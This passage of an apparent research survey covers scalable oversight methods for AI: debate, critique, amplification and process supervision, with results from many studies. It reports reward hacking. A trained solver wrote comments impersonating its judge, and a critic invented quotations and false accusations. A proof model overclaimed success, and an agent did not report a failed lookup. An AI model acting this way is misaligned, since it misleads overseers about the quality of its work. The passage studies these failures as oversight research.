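| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
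| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the safer estimate. The three pairings that benefited therefore gained about 7 to 16 points.

A pairing succeeded only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the two failed pairings, the critic had almost no such advantage. In all five pairings, a model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone was not enough for success.

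The judge also had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the failed pairings, judges checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony. With gpt-oss, the checking rate fell from 82% to 31%. Oversight failed here without any deception. A developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

Where debate worked, it mainly helped judges accept fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted, *b* in the earlier calculation, fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. When critics made mistakes, they usually failed to object to a bad answer and seldom invented faults.

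Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant, to match the extra computing that debate used, did not produce a similar gain in the two programming pairings where they tried it. A judge apparently gains more from one independent check than from further advocacy. If that holds elsewhere, a developer with an honest model could replace the debate with a single critique.

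However, five pairings is a small sample, and the three successful ones also involved the most capable models, so the two conditions may partly reflect general ability. The experiment covers tasks whose answers a program can verify, and it measured only the quality of the verdicts, without training a model on them.

### What training does to a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. They used answer keys only to measure the results.

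In the control condition, the model submitted a solution, and its reward was the fraction of eight judge votes in its favor. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and write comments impersonating the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

Answers that fool a judge don't always look strange. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) describes similar training on school mathematics, where the answers that exploited the judge were ordinary wrong solutions. A supervisor who watched only for bizarre behaviour would have missed them.

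In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded with the share of the votes the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than in the control condition, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

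This is the best evidence so far that an opponent is useful under the narrow assumption, but it also shows how the adversarial format can create dishonesty. In preliminary trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

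The researchers also tried instructing the critic in two ways, either to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, or to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both. It conceded often early in training and rarely by the end. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

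The critic's behavior can be explained without a hidden goal. It earned reward when the solver lost, which gave it an incentive to object to correct work, and its instructions to be fair did not outweigh that incentive. This is specification gaming as this report uses the term, and a developer who makes only the narrow assumption has to expect it. Rebuttals may also help more during training than Elasky and colleagues found they did with finished models. With the weakened judge, the judge and the solver both stayed more accurate when the solver could answer the critic than with a critique alone.

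An alternative is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the truth. When Kenton and colleagues tried this with an answer key, the critic was slow to learn to persuade the judge, although a separate test showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They suggest that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently to reward good critiques reliably.

### Cooperation in place of opposition

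If neither model wants to deceive, they might do better to work out together who is right than to debate. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult exam questions on which two capable models disagreed and exactly one was correct. In the debate condition, each model defended its first answer for five turns and could not change it. In the cooperative condition, called disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the verdict.

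The judges were right 62.1% of the time after cooperation, 49.2% after debate, and 19.6% on their own. When the two advisers argued for their own answers without seeing each other's arguments, the judges were right 57.0% of the time, so debate did worse than no interaction between the advisers. The ban on changing sides may explain much of this, because a debater that noticed its own mistake could not admit it.

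Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on honesty. They assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Both assumptions about hidden goals make it more plausible that the advisers generally follow instructions, so cooperation deserves more attention here than someone who feared a scheming model would give it.

But the weaker judge contributed very little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the sample the researchers examined, the judge adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Most remaining errors must therefore have come from sincere advisers agreeing on a false answer. On the hardest exam, judges working with one pair of advisers answered about 38% of questions correctly when the advisers cooperated and 57% when they gave advice independently. Always trusting the stronger adviser in each pair would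 have given 64.6% accuracy overall, slightly more than cooperation did, although a supervisor may not know which adviser is stronger.

Carro and colleagues saw a similar problem among judges. They gave model judges either a true or a false belief about a topic, showed them a debate, and then required panels of three to discuss it and agree. When all three judges were copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority tended to give way, and correct judges did so somewhat more often than incorrect ones. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that did not have to agree, where each judge was drawn at random from a pool of five models.

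The advantage of cooperation also disappeared with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues varied the judge for one pair of advisers, and the two stronger tiers of judges did about 3 to 4 points better after debate than after cooperation. Capable judges can apparently learn something from open disagreement that weak judges cannot.

Together with the results on single critiques, this suggests that honest models don't need to compete, but should form their views separately before comparing them. A critic that is free to agree and reports any remaining disagreement would meet both conditions and use fewer resources than either procedure.

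### Disputed facts

Mathematics and code are convenient for experiments because the answers are clear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, on which people already had firm opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Each judge gave an opinion on a claim, questioned one or two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o about it over three rounds, and then gave an opinion again.

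Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Accuracy barely changed with consultancy, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among judges with mainstream views and was not statistically significant among sceptics.

The consultant, however, had to argue for a random answer. The published counts imply that judges were right in about 84% of the sessions in which it argued for the truth and about 37% of those in which it argued for a falsehood. If the consultant chose its own side and judges reacted the same way, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and would do better above that.

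This estimate is rough, because a sincere consultant might argue differently and a debate between sincere models would also change. But it shows how much of debate's advantage can come from dishonesty that the researchers built into the comparison. An opponent is still most useful when an honest model is often wrong, or when nobody knows how often it is wrong.

Carro and colleagues ran a comparable trial on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started ten points lower, so it finished only 8.8 points ahead. When the researchers combined several people's judgments after the debate and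 gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from a debate in which one side always defends a falsehood. The small model's drop fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic does little for a judge who can't or won't check the claims. Success with human judges is therefore poor evidence that a developer's system will work if it uses cheap models as judges.

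A debater's style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side, either the right one or the wrong one, used a style that exploits a known bias, such as writing at greater length, using more jargon, repeating its first framing of the case or relying on logical fallacies. The facts of the story stayed the same. On average, judgments moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the altered style (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

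Liu and colleagues kept only the altered debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so arbitrary jargon would probably have less effect than they found. They also could not establish the effect of any single style. But a model can sway a judge through style without intending to. Under the strict assumption, an honest model with a wordy style would still win some arguments it should lose, though it would also win some it should win. Under the narrow assumption, training would push debaters towards whichever style worked best on the judge.

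### Guarantees against a powerful liar

Some of the theory becomes unnecessary if no model has hidden goals. The 2018 theorem required an honest debater that could run for exponentially many steps, which no real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. Without a dishonest side, nobody needs protection from its extra computing power, but limiting the computation the honest side needs would still be valuable.

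Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a single model with unlimited computing power. They prove that, given certain limits on how often a check can pass a false claim, the person's chance of ever accepting one stays below a chosen level, whatever the model does. In one example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule for conflicts by checking requirements at random, because a dishonest model could steer any more predictable choice away from the conflict. If there are 200 requirements and one conflict, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it, so the organiser has to check nearly every requirement to be confident.

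An honest model could tell the organiser which parts of the schedule it found difficult, and the organiser could start there. This would often save a lot of work, though it wouldn't reveal a conflict that the model had no reason to suspect. The organiser could also measure how often the model's past schedules contained conflicts and expect a similar rate in similar cases. Nobody could rely on that rate if a model might save its deception for an important occasion. Under the narrow assumption, the developer would have to measure the rate again after further training, because the model might have learned to make errors that the checks miss.

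Zhang and colleagues also account for mistakes by the human checker, which matter just as much when the model is honest. Their procedure rejects a claim if it fails any check, so adding checks catches more false claims but also gives the checker more chances to reject a true one by mistake. If the checker performs each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim has only about a 60% chance of passing all 50 checks in a set of 50.

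## Amplification: splitting a hard question into parts that can be checked

An organiser who checks a conference schedule one requirement at a time splits a hard question into easy ones. Amplification is a training method based on this idea. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or designing a transit system. No single person can judge such work well, and its results may take years to appear.

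### The training loop

Their version, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person takes a hard question and asks smaller questions whose answers would help.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer directly, and the person starts again with the improved model.

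At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns only what the person can answer alone. The model can then help the person answer slightly harder questions. The person and several copies of the model together only have to do a little better than a single copy for the model to have something to learn. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

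To compare two transit designs, for example, the person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Weighing these requires value judgements, which the model is supposed to learn from how the person combines the answers, because nobody has written them down as a reward function.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, with a short program in place of the person. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after *k* repeats of the same shuffle. For an even *k*, the program asked where the item would be after half as many shuffles, then asked the same question again from that position. The model learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas learning from correct answers took tens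 of millions of examples. Accuracy fell slightly at each level because a harder question depends on several right answers from the level below.

Christiano and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't show whether people can split real problems. Seven years later, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

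### Models that help the judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which uses helper models to judge answers rather than produce them. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the person uses their reports to score the novel. The developer has already trained the helpers on these simpler tasks in the same way. Once trained, the novel-writing model can help people judge work on a harder task.

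For the method to work, judging has to be easier than producing, and the list of things to judge has to be complete. If no helper judges the dialogue, for example, training may push it in any direction that raises the other scores, which would be specification gaming.

### Two promises

Both methods were meant to extend supervision to questions that the supervisor could not answer or judge alone. They were also meant to make each model trustworthy by having a trustworthy team train it. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes this second aim as building strong systems "directly with integrated alignment". The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling compares the argument to a proof by induction: if the first model is aligned, and each one helps to train an aligned successor without errors growing too large, then all of them are aligned.

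If no model has hidden goals, the second promise matters little, because no model has a hidden aim to pass on to the next. The first promise is unaffected. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, similarly separates the question of whether feedback is accurate enough from the question of whether people can detect and prevent deceptive behaviour.

Part of the induction argument is still useful as a claim about accuracy. Under the narrow assumption, a helper may have learned to please the judge, and its flattering reviews would distort the next model's training. Under the strict assumption, the helper may simply be wrong. The 2018 proposal left open whether such errors grow from one stage to the next or whether later stages can correct them.

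### A contract with fifty clauses

Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether each of fifty clauses does what the client wanted. If each answer has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To raise that to 95%, each answer would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

How much this matters depends on how the lawyer uses the answers. If the lawyer adds up the payments due under each clause, one wrong figure makes the total wrong. But if the lawyer is looking for harmful clauses and the contract contains exactly one, the model has a 99% chance of flagging it and a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm among the other 49. The lawyer then reads only the flagged clauses, about one and a half on average instead of fifty. Most of the errors are false alarms, which the lawyer can dismiss in a few minutes each.

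This works only if the harm is in a single clause. Clause 12 might limit the client's liability and clause 41 might remove the limit, and nobody would find the problem without asking about the two clauses together. But fifty clauses form 1,225 pairs, so asking about every pair would produce about twelve false alarms at the same 1% rate.

Repetition can reduce some errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a model answer each small question repeatedly until one answer led by *k* votes. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

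*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

When *p* is 99% and the winning answer must lead by two votes, that answer has a 99.99% chance of being right. The chance that all fifty answers about the contract are right then rises from 61% to 99.5%. Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Their system solved a twenty-disk version, which took over a million moves, without an error.

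However, the puzzle's steps were already defined, and voting only works if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a model misunderstands a legal term, it will probably do so on every attempt, and the wrong answer will win the vote.

### Summaries of whole books

The best-known large test of splitting with human judges is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). In it, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly fiction, that averaged over 100,000 words. The model could take in only about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, so a simple rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left.

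People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text it directly summarised, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting judgements without splitting the task would have cost over 50 times as much.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020. Each book had two paid readers, who summarised it and rated the model's summaries. The best model scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level because they contained errors from every level.

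Judging each level separately saves a lot of reading, but it also explains some of these errors, because a person who compares a summary with the summaries beneath it can't tell if one of those was already wrong. They can still trace a suspicious claim down to the original passage, which they couldn't do if a model had summarised the book in one go.

### What gets lost between the parts

In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. GPT-3 had only that passage as input, and its summary said that he had asked for her hand in marriage. This was a reasonable guess from the passage alone, and the error came from missing context rather than a hidden goal.

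One reply is that a better split can preserve more of the context. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages, though evidently this was not always enough. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a better split. Suppose several models each search part of a list for the second-smallest number in the whole list. If each reports only the second-smallest number in its part, the right answer may not be reported, because it could be the smallest number in its part. If each instead reports its two smallest numbers, whoever combines the reports can always find the answer.

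One paper on splitting long texts distinguishes three sources of error: missed links between parts, mistakes within a part, which become more common as the text gets longer, and mistakes in combining the results. Splitting reduces mistakes within a part but makes the other two kinds possible. On texts of 128,000 tokens, with models from 2024, splitting was better than a single pass for finding numbers, answering questions and writing summaries. It failed when the model had to guess which character's name had been removed from a long dialogue, because the clues were spread throughout the text.

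### Judgements that do not split

Some judgements are about the whole rather than any one part. In a novel, for example, resentment may build up through details that are each too small to mention in a chapter summary. In oversight, the most awkward example is judging whether an AI system has behaved suspiciously.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine parts each. It answered the parts it was confident about and passed the rest to people without special expertise. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 10 points on factual search questions and 25 points on the QuALITY reading test. It did not change on tests of spotting deception, and it fell by almost 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. In the deception tests, the model had split up the topic of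 the conversation. If a suspicious assistant gave gardening advice, people were asked about gardening, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

These samples were very small, with 122 test questions across eight sets. The reading result is also weaker evidence for human oversight than it looks, because the model passed only 0.5% of those parts to people.

A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), required the model to explain why each part mattered to the original question. Over 3,957 questions, the accuracy of groups of three raters rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% when the questions were split. But on the questions the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They also became worse at recognising unsafe plans, dropping from 89.7% to 84.9%.

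Shi and colleagues compared conditions but did not establish what caused the difference between them. They found that people mostly reviewed parts the model had already filled in, which made up 96% of all parts on one set of questions. If this caused the difference, splitting a question is not enough, and people should answer at least some parts before they see the model's answers. Asking the model to flag its low-confidence answers would help only somewhat, because a Claude Sonnet model, given one right and one wrong answer, had higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time.

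Another reply is to divide the supervision by expertise instead of dividing the question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes that experts say which answers are wrong, even if none of them can say which is right. For instance, a cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Developers can train a model on many such judgements, although each contains less information than a correct answer.

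### Whether stronger models still need it

GPT-3 had to split a book because it could not take in the whole text. Newer models can take in far more, so splitting might become unnecessary. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested this with GPT-5. In one condition, GPT-5 read the entire text in a single pass. In the others, the text was in a file and GPT-5 wrote code to search it, either working alone or handing pieces to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini.

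| How GPT-5 worked | Search in 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0 (too long to fit) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no other models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code and one level of helpers | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code and up to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Helpers made the most difference on OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost every line of the text, and OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on almost every pair of entries. A single pass failed completely on OOLONG-Pairs, even though the text fit in the context window. For finding a few facts in many documents, nearly all of the benefit came from being able to search with code.

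More splitting can make results worse. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, adding a second level of helpers lowered the OOLONG score from 48 to 26, partly because the model often made coding errors and the helpers repeated them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the work with two other open models, reports redundant calls, long delays and sharply rising costs.

The way a question is split also matters. On a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with helpers and 65.6% when the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems. Without the hints, helpers lowered its score in mathematics from 26% to 5.6%. All of these results are about particular models, and future ones may need neither hints nor helpers.

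But they measure how well a model answers, while a supervisor splits a question to make the answer easier to check. Even if a model could review a contract of several thousand pages perfectly in one pass, the lawyer couldn't confirm this in one pass. Fifty answers that each refer to a clause would still be easier to check than a single verdict. The last step of the training loop discards the parts and teaches the model to answer directly, but a supervisor who doubts the direct answer can always ask the model to split the question again and check the parts.

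### Delegation without anyone checking the parts

Many AI agents now split a task, hand the parts to other agents and combine the results. This has the same structure as amplification, but people often don't see the parts. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that asked another to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, the second agent did not report this, and the first kept sending requests that failed in the same way. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) warns that users may not see enough of the work to notice such failures.

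Delegation can still count as amplification when no person takes part in a given task. Christiano and colleagues had a model imitate the person's part, and expected capable models to take over some of the splitting. But their model learned from a person's decisions how to split questions and combine answers, and those decisions alone set the standard for a good answer. Agents that divide work in whatever way earns the highest reward lack this human standard, so their delegation extends what models can do without improving anyone's ability to supervise them.

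*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes checking only the final result from inspecting the intermediate steps, and connects the second with scalable oversight. A developer could inspect a random sample of the parts, or have the parts inspected by a model that people have tested on parts with known answers. But a random sample would usually miss a single bad part, as with the conference schedule. If the developer then trains the next model on the combined answers, as iterated amplification requires, that model will also learn from the parts nobody checked.

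## Process supervision: grading the steps of a solution

The parts that nobody checks can also be steps within a single answer, because outcome supervision scores only the final result. Process supervision grades the steps as well. Suppose someone asks a model to add 17, 28 and 15, and it writes:

1. 17 + 28 = 35
2. 35 + 15 = 60

The total is right only because the model lost a ten in the first line and gained one in the second. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, and training on that grade makes the model more likely to add this way again. Process supervision marks the first line as wrong.

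Such errors do occur, though they are rarely this neat. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12. A student who needed the explanation would have learned nothing from it, though the researchers deliberately chose a bad example.

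### How a model learns to grade steps

People can't grade every step of every solution, so developers train a model, usually called a process reward model, to do it. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's attempt. The annotators marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labelled steps from 1,560 solutions, and the researchers trained a language model to predict each step's label.

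For comparison, they trained another grader on labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. From the sum above, this grader would learn that both lines were correct.

A developer can use either grader to choose among solutions. In this experiment, a model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the grader estimated the chance that each solution was correct. The researchers grouped the solutions by final answer, added up the estimates in each group, and chose the answer with the highest total. They then kept the highest-scoring solution that reached that answer.

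The grader can also supply the reward in training. The model generates 96 versions of the next step, the procedure keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats until the solution is complete. The developer then trains the model on the finished solutions.

### Right answers with wrong steps

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. The researchers counted wrong answers, and also had people read the solutions with right answers and count how many contained at least one wrong step.

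| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
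| Imitation, then reward from the step-trained grader | Step-trained grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitating human solutions counts as process supervision here because the model learns every step from a person. It led to about as many right answers as rewarding final answers did, but fewer of them had faulty steps. At these rates, checking 100 final answers against an answer key would pass about 15 solutions with faulty steps in the first row and 3 in the fourth.

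The human readers often disagreed about which steps were wrong. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both readers had to object and 31.7% if one objection were enough, so the small differences between the two graders mean little. Uesato and colleagues were surprised that the outcome-trained grader did so well. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They also warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in other domains a bad step can help. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

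A system can also use a grader's score to decide when to withhold an answer. When the system in the fourth row was allowed to decline 30% of the questions, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes a later, larger experiment on MATH, a harder set of problems. OpenAI had collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. A model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a step-trained grader and an outcome-trained grader each picked the solution it rated highest. The step-trained grader's picks were right more often, on 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. Its lead grew as the number of solutions increased, which fits the greater risk of error when a weak judge has more answers to choose from.

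OpenAI called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that a method with safety benefits improved performance instead of reducing it. But it said nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

### Why step graders fell short

Much of the later progress in mathematical reasoning came from rewarding final answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a paper on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) say that this approach improved language models from poor performance to near-perfect scores in some leading competitions within a year. Rewarding final answers requires no step labels, because a program can compare each answer with the key.

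Step labels are expensive, especially where the annotators have to be experts. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. But this score depends on final answers, so a false step can still score well. The first line of the sum above would do so if the model often recovered the lost ten in later steps.

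Other tasks don't divide into steps that are clearly right or wrong. An AI agent might open a file that turns out to be irrelevant, and whether this was a mistake depends on the information available to it at the time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that step graders for agents have to estimate the value of an action from its eventual results. *PRO-Step* (2026) finds that research on step graders is still mostly about formal reasoning, although *BioPRM* (2026) applies step graders to biology lab protocols and cites similar work in medicine.

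Even in mathematics, step graders typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than a general model prompted to criticise each step, according to a finding cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's systematic errors, much as models did with human judges.

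*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the learned grader with a program that checks each step against a declared rule. Such a rule is harder to fool, but it only works where developers can write down what counts as a valid step.

### Grading proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao and colleagues report that models rewarded for final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and often called proofs valid despite obvious flaws. Human graders were the obvious alternative. But in June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of long proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

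DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. The score covers the whole proof but depends on whether the steps are correct. Experts scored the proofs used for training. At first the verifier earned full reward for matching an expert's score, even if it had invented the faults it listed. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults existed and justified the score. This critique of a critique addresses a problem that also occurs in debate, where critics invent faults.

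The average quality of the verifier's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, so part of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

The verifier next served as the judge for a model that wrote proofs. When asked to assess its own work, this model tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made the reward depend partly on the self-assessment. If *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *t* is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

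0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*t* − *s*|)*m*

A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect earns 0. The same proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes the proof's faults, and a correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1. The model therefore earns more by admitting faults it can't fix.

In the last two rounds of training, models produced all the new labels for the verifier. The verifier examined each proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if enough checks confirmed it. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

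For the hardest competition problems, the system kept improving a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the system had completed 16 rounds. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The human grading matters because the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so all 64 checks could miss the same error.

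### The 722 manuscripts

Experts can grade competition proofs because the problems have known solutions. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in February that the correctness of proofs for research problems is hard to establish without expert review. In October, it published far more proofs than experts could quickly review, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

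Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If each family has one main result, that left more than 200 results for people to check.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. A sign error is the kind of mistake that step-by-step checking should catch, and it does not suggest a hidden goal.

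Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

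Mathematicians have other AI-assisted work to check. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These could help readers decide how far to trust the unformalised proofs, because an accepted proof is less likely to be correct when more of the model's attempts are wrong. By the earlier formula, if a grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of incorrect ones, 95% of the accepted proofs are correct when half of the attempts are correct, but only 68% are when a tenth of the attempts are correct.

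Nobody has to judge the individual steps of a solution that has a complete Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, all with complete Lean proofs. An invalid step fails Lean's check whether the author was mistaken or lying, so hidden goals hardly matter for this part of the work.

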